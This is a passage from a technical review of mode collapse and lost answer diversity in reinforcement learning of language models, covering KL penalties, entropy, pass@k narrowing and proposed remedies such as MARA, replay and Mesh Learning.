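A and B end at 50% each and C at zero. This suits tasks where outcomes are simply right or wrong, but it can lower the average reward when rewards are graded. If one outcome earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability, and the average reward is 0.18.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid that has two equally rewarded end points. An agent can reach the first by 35 paths and the second by 7. An agent trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both early in training but later reached the first nearly every time. The layout explains only part of this, since an agent that chose evenly among all 42 paths would reach the first end point 83% of the time. With inverse probability scaling, the agent kept reaching both about equally often, although it still used only a few of the paths to each.

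On the grid with four high-reward regions, the scaling reduced the distance between the distribution of the policy's end points and the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. The table gives the share of valid answers that each trained model produced over repeated sampling. FlowRL is an earlier method that also tries to match probabilities to rewards.

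| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the comparison leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show how many answers GRPO had lost. The result on the causal task also ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on two settings, the group size and the lowest probability the method allowed in its estimates. The table uses the best combination.

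A program can easily check whether two causal graphs are the same, but essays and long proofs are harder to compare. If every answer in a group counts as a different outcome, each has the same estimated probability. The scaling then multiplies all rewards by the same number, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that large outcome spaces make the estimates unreliable.

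### What a KL penalty aims for

With the usual KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best possible policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

Here y is an answer, R(y) is its reward, π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

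If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. In the three-answer example, with the starting policy as the reference model and β set to 0.22, the best policy gives 59.4% A, 39.6% B and 1% C. Its success rate is 99%, and the split between A and B stays at 60 to 40, whereas plain gradient ascent had an 83 to 17 split at the same success rate. A strong enough penalty can therefore remove the collapse, contrary to the claim that regularisation only delays it.

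An entropy bonus can even make the split more equal. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, adding a bonus of strength η, measured over whole answers, changes the best policy to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( β/(β+η) ) · exp( R(y)/(β+η) )

If η equals β, the 60 to 40 split becomes 55 to 45.

However, small differences in reward have a large effect. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.9, a β of 0.01 multiplies the odds in A's favour by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At the commonly used β of 0.001, the factor is about 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is sound, but a probability this small doesn't prevent collapse in practice.

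When one answer has a higher reward and the other is more likely under the reference model, β determines which one the policy favors. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two peaks, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but about seven times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the policy's preference switches at β ≈ 0.13. In their experiment, the lower-reward peak had more probability at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward peak had more at β = 0.10.

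One explanation is that the objective itself often specifies a narrow policy, whatever algorithm optimises it. This explains why a policy can settle on one answer when the reward model scores it only slightly higher than the others. It also explains why ordinary RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) doesn't make a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives more likely relative to other correct answers. But it doesn't explain how a 60 to 40 split between two answers becomes 97 to 3 when their rewards are equal, because the policy that maximises the objective would keep the original split.

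One of their own experiments has the same gap. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most of these settled on 1, which the model had preferred before training. The runs that settled on 2 reversed that preference, which the formula for the best policy never does when rewards are equal, so the path that training took must have played a part.

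### Why training may miss that target

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that is always correct gets the same average reward, whether it uses one answer or many. Adding a small KL penalty selects one of these policies. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In the three-answer example, the filtered model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%.

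But a small β also makes the penalty weak during training. Suppose β is 0.001 and the model has reached the 99.9% row of the first table. The reward still raises the log-odds of A over B at a rate of 0.00086, while the penalty lowers them at a rate of 0.00029. The penalty outweighs the reward only when mistakes are even rarer. Exact gradient ascent would then return to a split near 60 to 40, but this would take far longer than reaching 99% success did.

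Dymetman found similar behaviour in a toy language model that writes three-token sequences. The model collapsed when trained with a small β, even though the gradients were exact and the model could represent the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the outcome depends on the starting policy as well as the training objective.

A limited model can make the problem worse. In the main version of the experiment, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, but the easiest way to be correct reliably is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put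 97% on 000 alone.

Dymetman argues that the model could have produced much more variety, because another policy of the same kind came far closer to the filtered model. However, that policy was correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. In this example, the collapse happens largely because a model that can use too little of the earlier sequence has to give up variety to become accurate.

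### Would forward KL help?

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called *reverse KL*. Swapping the two policies gives *forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π). When fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. Some researchers therefore blame reverse KL for mode collapse and recommend forward KL instead.

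GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition can fail for reinforcement learning. The bell curve has to choose because it is too simple to match both peaks, whereas a flexible enough policy can match both by minimising either divergence. Furthermore, a forward KL penalty combined with a reward has its own best policy:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they again keep the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, the three-answer example ends at 57% A, 38% B and 5% C. Forward KL leaves the split between A and B at 60 to 40. GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that, except in trivial cases, training with this penalty doesn't minimise forward KL to any fixed target, so it may lack the properties people expect from forward KL.

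Forward KL can still make a practical difference. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.9, a forward penalty with β = 0.01 multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 34, compared with 22,000 for the reverse penalty. It also raises the scores of answers that have become rare faster than the reverse penalty does. If B has fallen to 1% while A has risen to 98%, the forward penalty raises B's score at a rate of 0.19·β, compared with 0.04·β for the reverse penalty. As B becomes rarer, the reverse penalty's rate falls towards zero, but the forward penalty's doesn't.

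This may be why experiments with forward KL have had some success. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) criticises standard RLVR for relying on reverse KL, and Dymetman reports that the alternatives improved both single-answer accuracy and results over many attempts.

Others apply forward KL to a target based on the rewards instead of using it as a penalty. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, give each answer in a group a target share that depends on its reward:

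target share of answer i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

They then train the model to match these shares, using a squared error instead of forward KL because the squared error is more stable. Two correct answers in the group have the same target share, even if the model currently prefers one of them. On a set of hard optimisation problems, this raised the average quality of solutions from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal benchmark. The gain is modest, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many different solutions the model could find.

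The lack of an entropy bonus does not fully explain collapse. In one account, the target of ordinary training shrinks to the single highest-scoring answer without that bonus, but the formula used in that account gives equal shares to all answers that tie for the highest score, as correct answers do in RLVR.

### Raising the reward for less familiar answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the best policy gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), works on each batch of answers:

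1. Choose a threshold τ for a good answer.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one that the reference model finds most likely, and call it the anchor z.
3. Give every good answer y the new reward R(z) + β·[ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ].
4. Leave the rewards of the other answers unchanged.

In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.04. This difference exactly offsets the reference model's preference for A, so the best policy gives them equal probability. When every answer in a group is correct, this small difference is the only one between their rewards.

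On the task of choosing between 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and in the right format. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to a prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after ordinary training with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO. With MARA it was 4.14 using reverse KL and 4.62 using forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result stands out. MARA also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell about as much with MARA as with ordinary training, from 0.220 before training to 0.186 or 0.193 with MARA.

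MARA treats every answer above the threshold τ as equally good, so setting τ too low removes useful differences in quality. MARA also removes the reference model's preference for natural language among correct answers. The optimal policy would be as likely to produce a mathematics solution full of nonsense that ends with the right number as a clear one. Training may never reach such answers, but a checker that looks only at the final number would not prevent them.

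GX-Chen et al. and Sinha et al. both tested their methods on designing molecules meant to bind to a protein and be practical to make. They used REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this purpose, as the baseline. MARA increased the number of distinct good molecules by 4% to 12%, though some of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. It didn't consistently increase the variety of the molecules' structures.

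Much of inverse probability scaling's large apparent advantage over REINVENT may come from an unusually weak baseline. On a task that allowed only certain chemical reactions, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 good molecules in 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found one. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of that task, REINVENT needed only 1,427 evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules.

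### Does the update equation cause collapse?

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a 2023 post, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute mode collapse to the usual formula for the advantage. They imagine a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5, each with a starting probability of 50%. Training subtracts a baseline from each reward, and in this example the baseline is the last reward received, starting from 0.

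The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 73%. The baseline is now 1, so a "party" has an advantage of −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. The "party" also lowers the baseline to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability rises to 88%. The cycle can repeat without limit, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 100%.

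An alternative, *action-conditioned TD error* (ACTDE), keeps a separate baseline for each action. Once the baselines match the rewards, 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", the error is zero and learning stops, with "wedding" at 62%. In the three-answer example, ACTDE adds 1 to the scores of A and B and nothing to the score of C. A and B keep their 60 to 40 split, but the success rate stops at 73%. This is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1. Multiplying the rewards by 4.6 would raise the success rate to 99%, just as lowering β to 0.22 does.

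Einhorn tested both formulas on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned this almost immediately. ACTDE at first alternated most of the time, then drifted towards choosing each move equally often, with inconsistent results across trials. It avoided settling on one strategy, even though this game had a single best one.

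One commenter on the post argued that the baseline swings because each new reward in the example completely replaces the old estimate, and thought poor exploration was the more important problem. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even when estimates are replaced this way. But collapse doesn't require the swings. With an exact baseline, "wedding" still has a positive advantage whenever "party" has any probability left, so the probability of "wedding" still approaches 100%. Another commenter noted that researchers already use KL and entropy terms to prevent collapse, partly because the best policy is easy to work out with those terms included.

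Commenters also objected to the goal of keeping both options, since an agent that can either save a life or commit murder should drop murder. The post's main example has a similar problem, because "wedding" earns twice as much as "party", so dropping "party" increases the expected reward. If both words earned 1, the baseline would settle at 1 after the first reward and neither word would be reinforced further. Turner later came to think that RLHF contributed less to mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the argument, although he still considered the analysis correct under its assumptions.

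## Does reinforcement learning narrow what a language model can solve?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language model more likely to solve a mathematics or coding problem on the first attempt. But when both models get hundreds of attempts per problem, the original model sometimes solves more problems than the trained one. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model has lost an ability or has only become less likely to use it.

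### One attempt or many

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that k attempts include a correct one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. A second model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The first model is more useful to someone who wants a single answer, and the second to someone who can check many answers automatically. The second is also easier to improve with GRPO, because problems that a model never solves provide no training signal.

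Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RLVR. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, all trained by other researchers using GRPO on school and competition problems. The trained models did better than their base versions at small k on all six benchmarks, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

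The pattern was the same on coding problems and on mathematics problems with pictures. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The number of Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time increased, but so did the number it never solved.

Training can lower the success rate on some problems even though it always rewards correct answers. GRPO rarely reinforces a solution that the model seldom finds, and updates from easier problems change the same weights. If those updates favour a method that works on most problems, they can make the model less likely to use the unusual method that a hard problem needs. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss partly to such interference, in an analysis that Huang, Xu and Li cite in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026).

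### Could the base models be guessing?

A checker that looks only at the final number also accepts lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Guessing also helps a varied model more than one that repeats the same wrong number, so it could produce the crossover by itself.

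To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks make pure guessing unlikely, though they cover very few of the hard problems where guessing matters most. The coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

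### Evidence that training adds solutions

In some other experiments, trained models stayed ahead of their base models even when each had several attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a wide and lasting lead for trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but its tests allowed at most 16 attempts. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more than that to catch up.

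*The Choice of Divergence* reports results with 8 to 64 attempts, depending on the benchmark. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 65.4% to 67.7%. The gain came from the easier benchmarks, and some of it may reflect only better formatting, since base models often produce answers that a checker can't read. Training lowered the model's score from 63.3% to 56.6% on the 2024 AIME and from 56.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, a loss of two problems out of 30 on each exam. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the overall average from 55.1% to 51.8%. The effect of training therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the test.

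In a small experiment, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. After supervised training on example paths, they trained it with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. The model discovered correct paths that were not among the examples, learned from them, and did better than with supervised training alone.

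The model's paths kept getting less varied even after it solved every training problem. Each correct path earned a reward of 1, with no average subtracted, so every sampled path became more likely and chance differences in which paths were sampled kept adding up. GRPO removes this pressure once every answer in a group is correct, but updates from other problems can still change the answers.

Yue and colleagues found that changing the algorithm made little difference. They trained a model with six algorithms, and its pass@1 on new problems stayed 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether training on a much larger scale would eventually extend what a model can solve.

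Learning from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every k tested. The smaller model could therefore learn to solve more problems, and the limit came from learning only from its own attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but this comparison doesn't show how much of its skill came from that training.

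### Sharpening or lost ability?

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly *sharpens* a model, meaning that it raises the probability of correct solutions the model could already produce. They also argue that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Pass@k alone can't establish either claim, because it depends on the number of attempts.

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, the chance drops to 23%, so the problem will usually look unsolvable even though the model can still solve it. Even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Yue and colleagues also sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so a solution that needed a less likely token at any point could never appear.

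Their evidence for sharpening includes a comparison of *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical answers. But they compared answers to only two problems, and an average can hide one decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by just 1.4%.

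A better test would estimate the success rate on each problem from thousands of attempts and check the reasoning in them. It would then try to recover the missing solutions, for example by sampling more randomly, hinting at a method or retraining briefly on a few examples. If success returned quickly, the training had suppressed the ability, but if it took as long as teaching the method from scratch, the ability was probably gone. The strongest evidence for a new ability would be a problem that the trained model solves often and the base model fails in thousands of attempts, even with hints.

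In one test, Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low randomness explains only part of the gap.

The distinction matters less to a user with one attempt. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it half the time has become far more useful, even if it has learned nothing new in Yue and colleagues' sense.

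### Can a different penalty preserve coverage?

*The Choice of Divergence* blames the usual reverse KL penalty, and the lack of any penalty in some methods, for the fall in pass@k. Its proposed method, DPH-RL, works as follows:

1. Before training, sample eight answers to each problem from the original model.
2. Put the problems that it solves almost every time in one set and the rest in another.
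3. On the harder set, train for reward with no penalty at all.
4. On the easier set, ignore the reward and penalise the model for moving away from stored correct answers by the original model.

The method's last step uses either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both policies with their average. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird resembles the training data, while Spider uses other databases. The last column is the average on six sets of mathematics problems, with several attempts at each problem.

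| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did about equally well. The large differences were on tasks unlike the training data, where DPH-RL kept much more of the original model's ability. Among divergences between reverse and forward KL, those closer to forward KL gave higher pass@16, which fits the trade-off between precision and coverage that Dymetman describes.

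These results can be reconciled with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the direction of KL isn't decisive. Their formulas describe the best policy for a given reward and penalty, but two penalties with similar best policies can lead to different results in practice. Besides changing the direction, DPH-RL stops training for reward on problems the model has mastered and keeps rehearsing stored correct answers. It estimates forward KL from the original model's answers, so it can restore a solution that the current policy no longer produces. Training usually estimates reverse KL from the current policy's own answers, which can't include such a solution.

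The amount of rehearsal also matters. When the researchers used every problem for both reward and rehearsal with the JS version, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, slightly above the base model's, but the success rate with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

Experiments that change only the penalty give mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model more random than was useful. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to GRPO, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower.

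*The Choice of Divergence* also reports that models trained with GRPO or its variant DAPO still solved only about 85% of the problems the base model had solved in eight attempts. Some of that loss would appear even without training, because a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has only a 57% chance of solving it again in eight new attempts. Comparing the trained model with a second set of attempts by the base model would separate this effect from forgetting.

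### Similar answers after preference training

Researchers noticed a loss of variety in preference training before RLVR became common. Later work often cites *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that RLHF can make a model's answers less diverse. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) lists several other early reports, including one that models trained with RLHF expressed a limited range of political views. It calls the switch from supervised training to reinforcement learning with reverse KL "one plausible explanation" for this loss of variety.

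Newer measurements of variety depend on what counts as a different answer. In a 2025 chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, for example, one measure hardly changed while another fell. Counting different words takes little compute but can treat a rephrasing as a new idea. Using another model to judge whether answers differ makes the result depend on that model.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the problem by using tasks where a program can tell solutions apart. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task: colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints. The program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses.

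Simply counting the different correct solutions in a set of samples would favour accurate models. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions, while another is right 90% of the time and splits them 80 to 20. In eight attempts, the first finds an average of 0.67 different solutions and the second 1.80, although the second is more repetitive. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use *pairwise correct-mode diversity*,

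PCMD = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. This is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions. The first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.32.

They also tested seven leading commercial and open models, and all were accurate but repetitive. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems, and all 1,024 were correct. Two answers to the same problem used the same colouring 95.1% of the time. On the Python tasks, which have several hundred solutions on average, 512 attempts at a problem produced between one and four different solutions.

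Different models tended to settle on different solutions, so answers from two models together covered more than answers from either one alone. The test included only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training, RLVR or something else made them repetitive.

### Replaying solutions the model has found

d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the effect of RLVR directly by training small models. For Qwen2.5-3B, they compared PCMD before and after training with three methods on five kinds of task, and it fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Accuracy stayed level or improved, so the model lost alternative solutions rather than the ability to solve the problems.

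Their remedy stores the first correct example of each solution that the model finds during training. The model then practises all the stored solutions to a problem equally often, through the loss

L = −(1/n) · Σ log π(eᵢ) / |eᵢ|

where n is the number of stored solutions, eᵢ is one of them and |eᵢ| is its length in tokens. A solution found once therefore gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. They call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, another RLVR method, and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO.

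For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO and almost doubled the effective number of solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them gave about the same accuracy overall but less variety. So the gain in accuracy seems to come from keeping past successes, while replaying them equally often seems mainly to add variety.

Replay also helped the models handle changes to a task. When the researchers removed an ingredient or a colour, a set of eight answers from a model trained with replay was more likely to include one that still worked.

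The team compared replay with KL penalties of different strengths on the three kinds of task where the starting model solved enough problems to measure its diversity. On average, a KL penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity gave fewer correct answers than replay. But on the Python and ingredient tasks, the starting model's solutions were already varied enough that the KL penalty did better. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference model, and replay can preserve only the solutions that training happens to find.

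Replay needs no extra sampled answers, but it adds training updates and requires a program that can tell solutions apart. The largest model the researchers trained had 3 billion parameters. They also note that having more solutions isn't always more valuable, since an unusual solution may be costly or risky.

### When accuracy suddenly crashes

In long training runs, accuracy can rise for a while and then collapse. Huang and colleagues saw this in Qwen and Phi models, with five training methods that included KL and JS penalties. They attribute the collapse to a loss of variety in the models' reasoning strategies, and report that prompting a collapsed model to use another strategy became less and less effective.

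They define a strategy by how answers affect one another during training. For answer i, let Uᵢ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's weights. A small update on answer j, with learning rate η and advantage Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of answer i by about

η · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

If the product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, reinforcing one answer also reinforces the other. Two answers belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and interact with all the other answers in nearly the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, these strategies largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

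Their explanation rests on two theorems. The first applies to training with GRPO or two related methods. If accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100%, one strategy is very likely to take nearly all the probability for a question in fewer training steps than an answer has tokens. The theorem assumes that training and test questions come from the same source, that the learning rate is small enough for the length of the answers, and that training uses plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam instead, which can change how quickly one answer pulls ahead, as it did in the example with two correct answers.

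The second theorem says that high accuracy needs many strategies. With N test questions and at least m initial strategies for each, the total number must be at least

c · m · N^(accuracy − γ)

Here c is an unspecified constant, and γ is an upper limit on how often the strategies for one question produce the correct answer to another. The theorem requires γ to be small and every strategy to start with a reasonable share of the probability. With 500 questions, four strategies each, c = 1 and γ = 0, 40% accuracy requires at least 48 strategies and 80% accuracy requires at least 577.

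Huang and colleagues argue that training must eventually violate this bound, which causes the crash. But a model that kept a separate strategy for each of the 500 questions could still have 500 strategies, more than enough for 40% accuracy in this example. They address this gap with a further argument about how much entropy the model can lose, but that argument applies when m is large, and their cautious estimate of m for mathematics problems is four. The theorems therefore make a crash plausible but don't show when it must happen.

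Some evidence suggests that narrowing need not cause a crash. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training could concentrate on one strategy without a crash. Huang and colleagues explain that four answer options make γ close to 1, so the second theorem doesn't apply. GPT-5.6 Sol also got every graph-colouring answer right while usually repeating the same solution. But a model might reach different colourings by the same reasoning strategy, so repeating a colouring doesn't prove it has only one strategy.

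To detect the problem early, Huang and colleagues propose the *Mirrored Entanglement Index*:

MEI = ‖v₁ + … + v_G‖² / ( ‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_G‖² )

G is the number of answers in a group, and vᵢ is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the network's output scores. The index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals G when they are identical. The warning level is 1.013, three standard deviations above the average for two models before RLVR. In training with GRPO, the index passed this level early and rose sharply before accuracy collapsed, so passing the level indicates a risk of collapse but not when it will happen.

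The proposed remedy, *Mesh Learning*, has two parts. Before training, another language model briefly describes four possible strategies for each problem, and each description starts its own group of answers. During training, a penalty keeps the four strategies improving at similar rates. It measures how much the log-probability of each strategy's correct answers has risen since training began, and converts the four increases into shares p₁ to p₄ with the softmax formula. The penalty pushes each strategy down in proportion to pᵢ − 1/4, so with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it holds back the first strategy and helps the others. It has no effect if all four improve equally.

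The table gives accuracy averaged over four attempts per problem. The baseline is the best of GRPO, two related methods, and GRPO with a KL or JS penalty.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, best other method | Qwen2.5-7B, Mesh Learning | Qwen3-4B, best other method | Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
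| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 73.4% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA | 34.3% | 36.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

The largest gain, 13.4 points, is on an exam with only 30 problems, and the other seven gains are between 1.6 and 5.0 points. Mesh Learning also improved results on coding problems and for a Phi model. Giving the other methods the same descriptions helped little or not at all, so the penalty seems to matter more than the descriptions.

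All of this evidence comes from the team that designed the method. Their paper appeared in October 2026, so other teams have had little time to replicate the results.

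## Does keeping a policy random prevent collapse?

Many attempts to prevent collapse in language models track the entropy of the model's next-token choices and try to stop it from falling. How well this works depends on what kind of randomness the model is losing. Entropy can fall because the model has stopped making careless mistakes or because it has dropped a good method, and measuring entropy alone doesn't show which happened.

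### Trading entropy for accuracy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

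A formula with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

If a is 20 percentage points and b is 60, the formula predicts an accuracy of 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. The predicted ceiling is therefore b − a, and a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 has only about 2 points left to gain.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For Qwen2.5-7B, three training algorithms (GRPO, RLOO and PRIME) produced the same curve, which suggests that the formula's constants depend on the model and its training data.

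A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy both level off during a run, so a smooth curve could connect them even if progress stopped for another reason, such as a shortage of problems at the right difficulty. The formula also gives lower accuracy at higher entropy. Raising a model's entropy along the same curve would therefore make it worse, so a successful remedy has to change the curve. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship isn't universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training answers from another source.

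### Why entropy falls

The same paper derives the fall in entropy from the softmax formula, with a score z for each token. If an update changes each score by Δz, the probability of token a changes by about

π(a) · ( Δz(a) − average Δz )

Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

change in H ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) )

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the more likely tokens also tend to get the larger increases. Under the natural gradient, Δz is the learning rate η times the advantage A, so

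change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), A(a) )

The ordinary policy gradient has π(a)·A(a) in place of A(a).

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If only the likely token leads to a correct answer, the tokens' advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.198, so entropy falls. If only the rare token leads to a correct answer, the covariance is −0.198, and entropy rises until that token's probability passes 50%, then falls.

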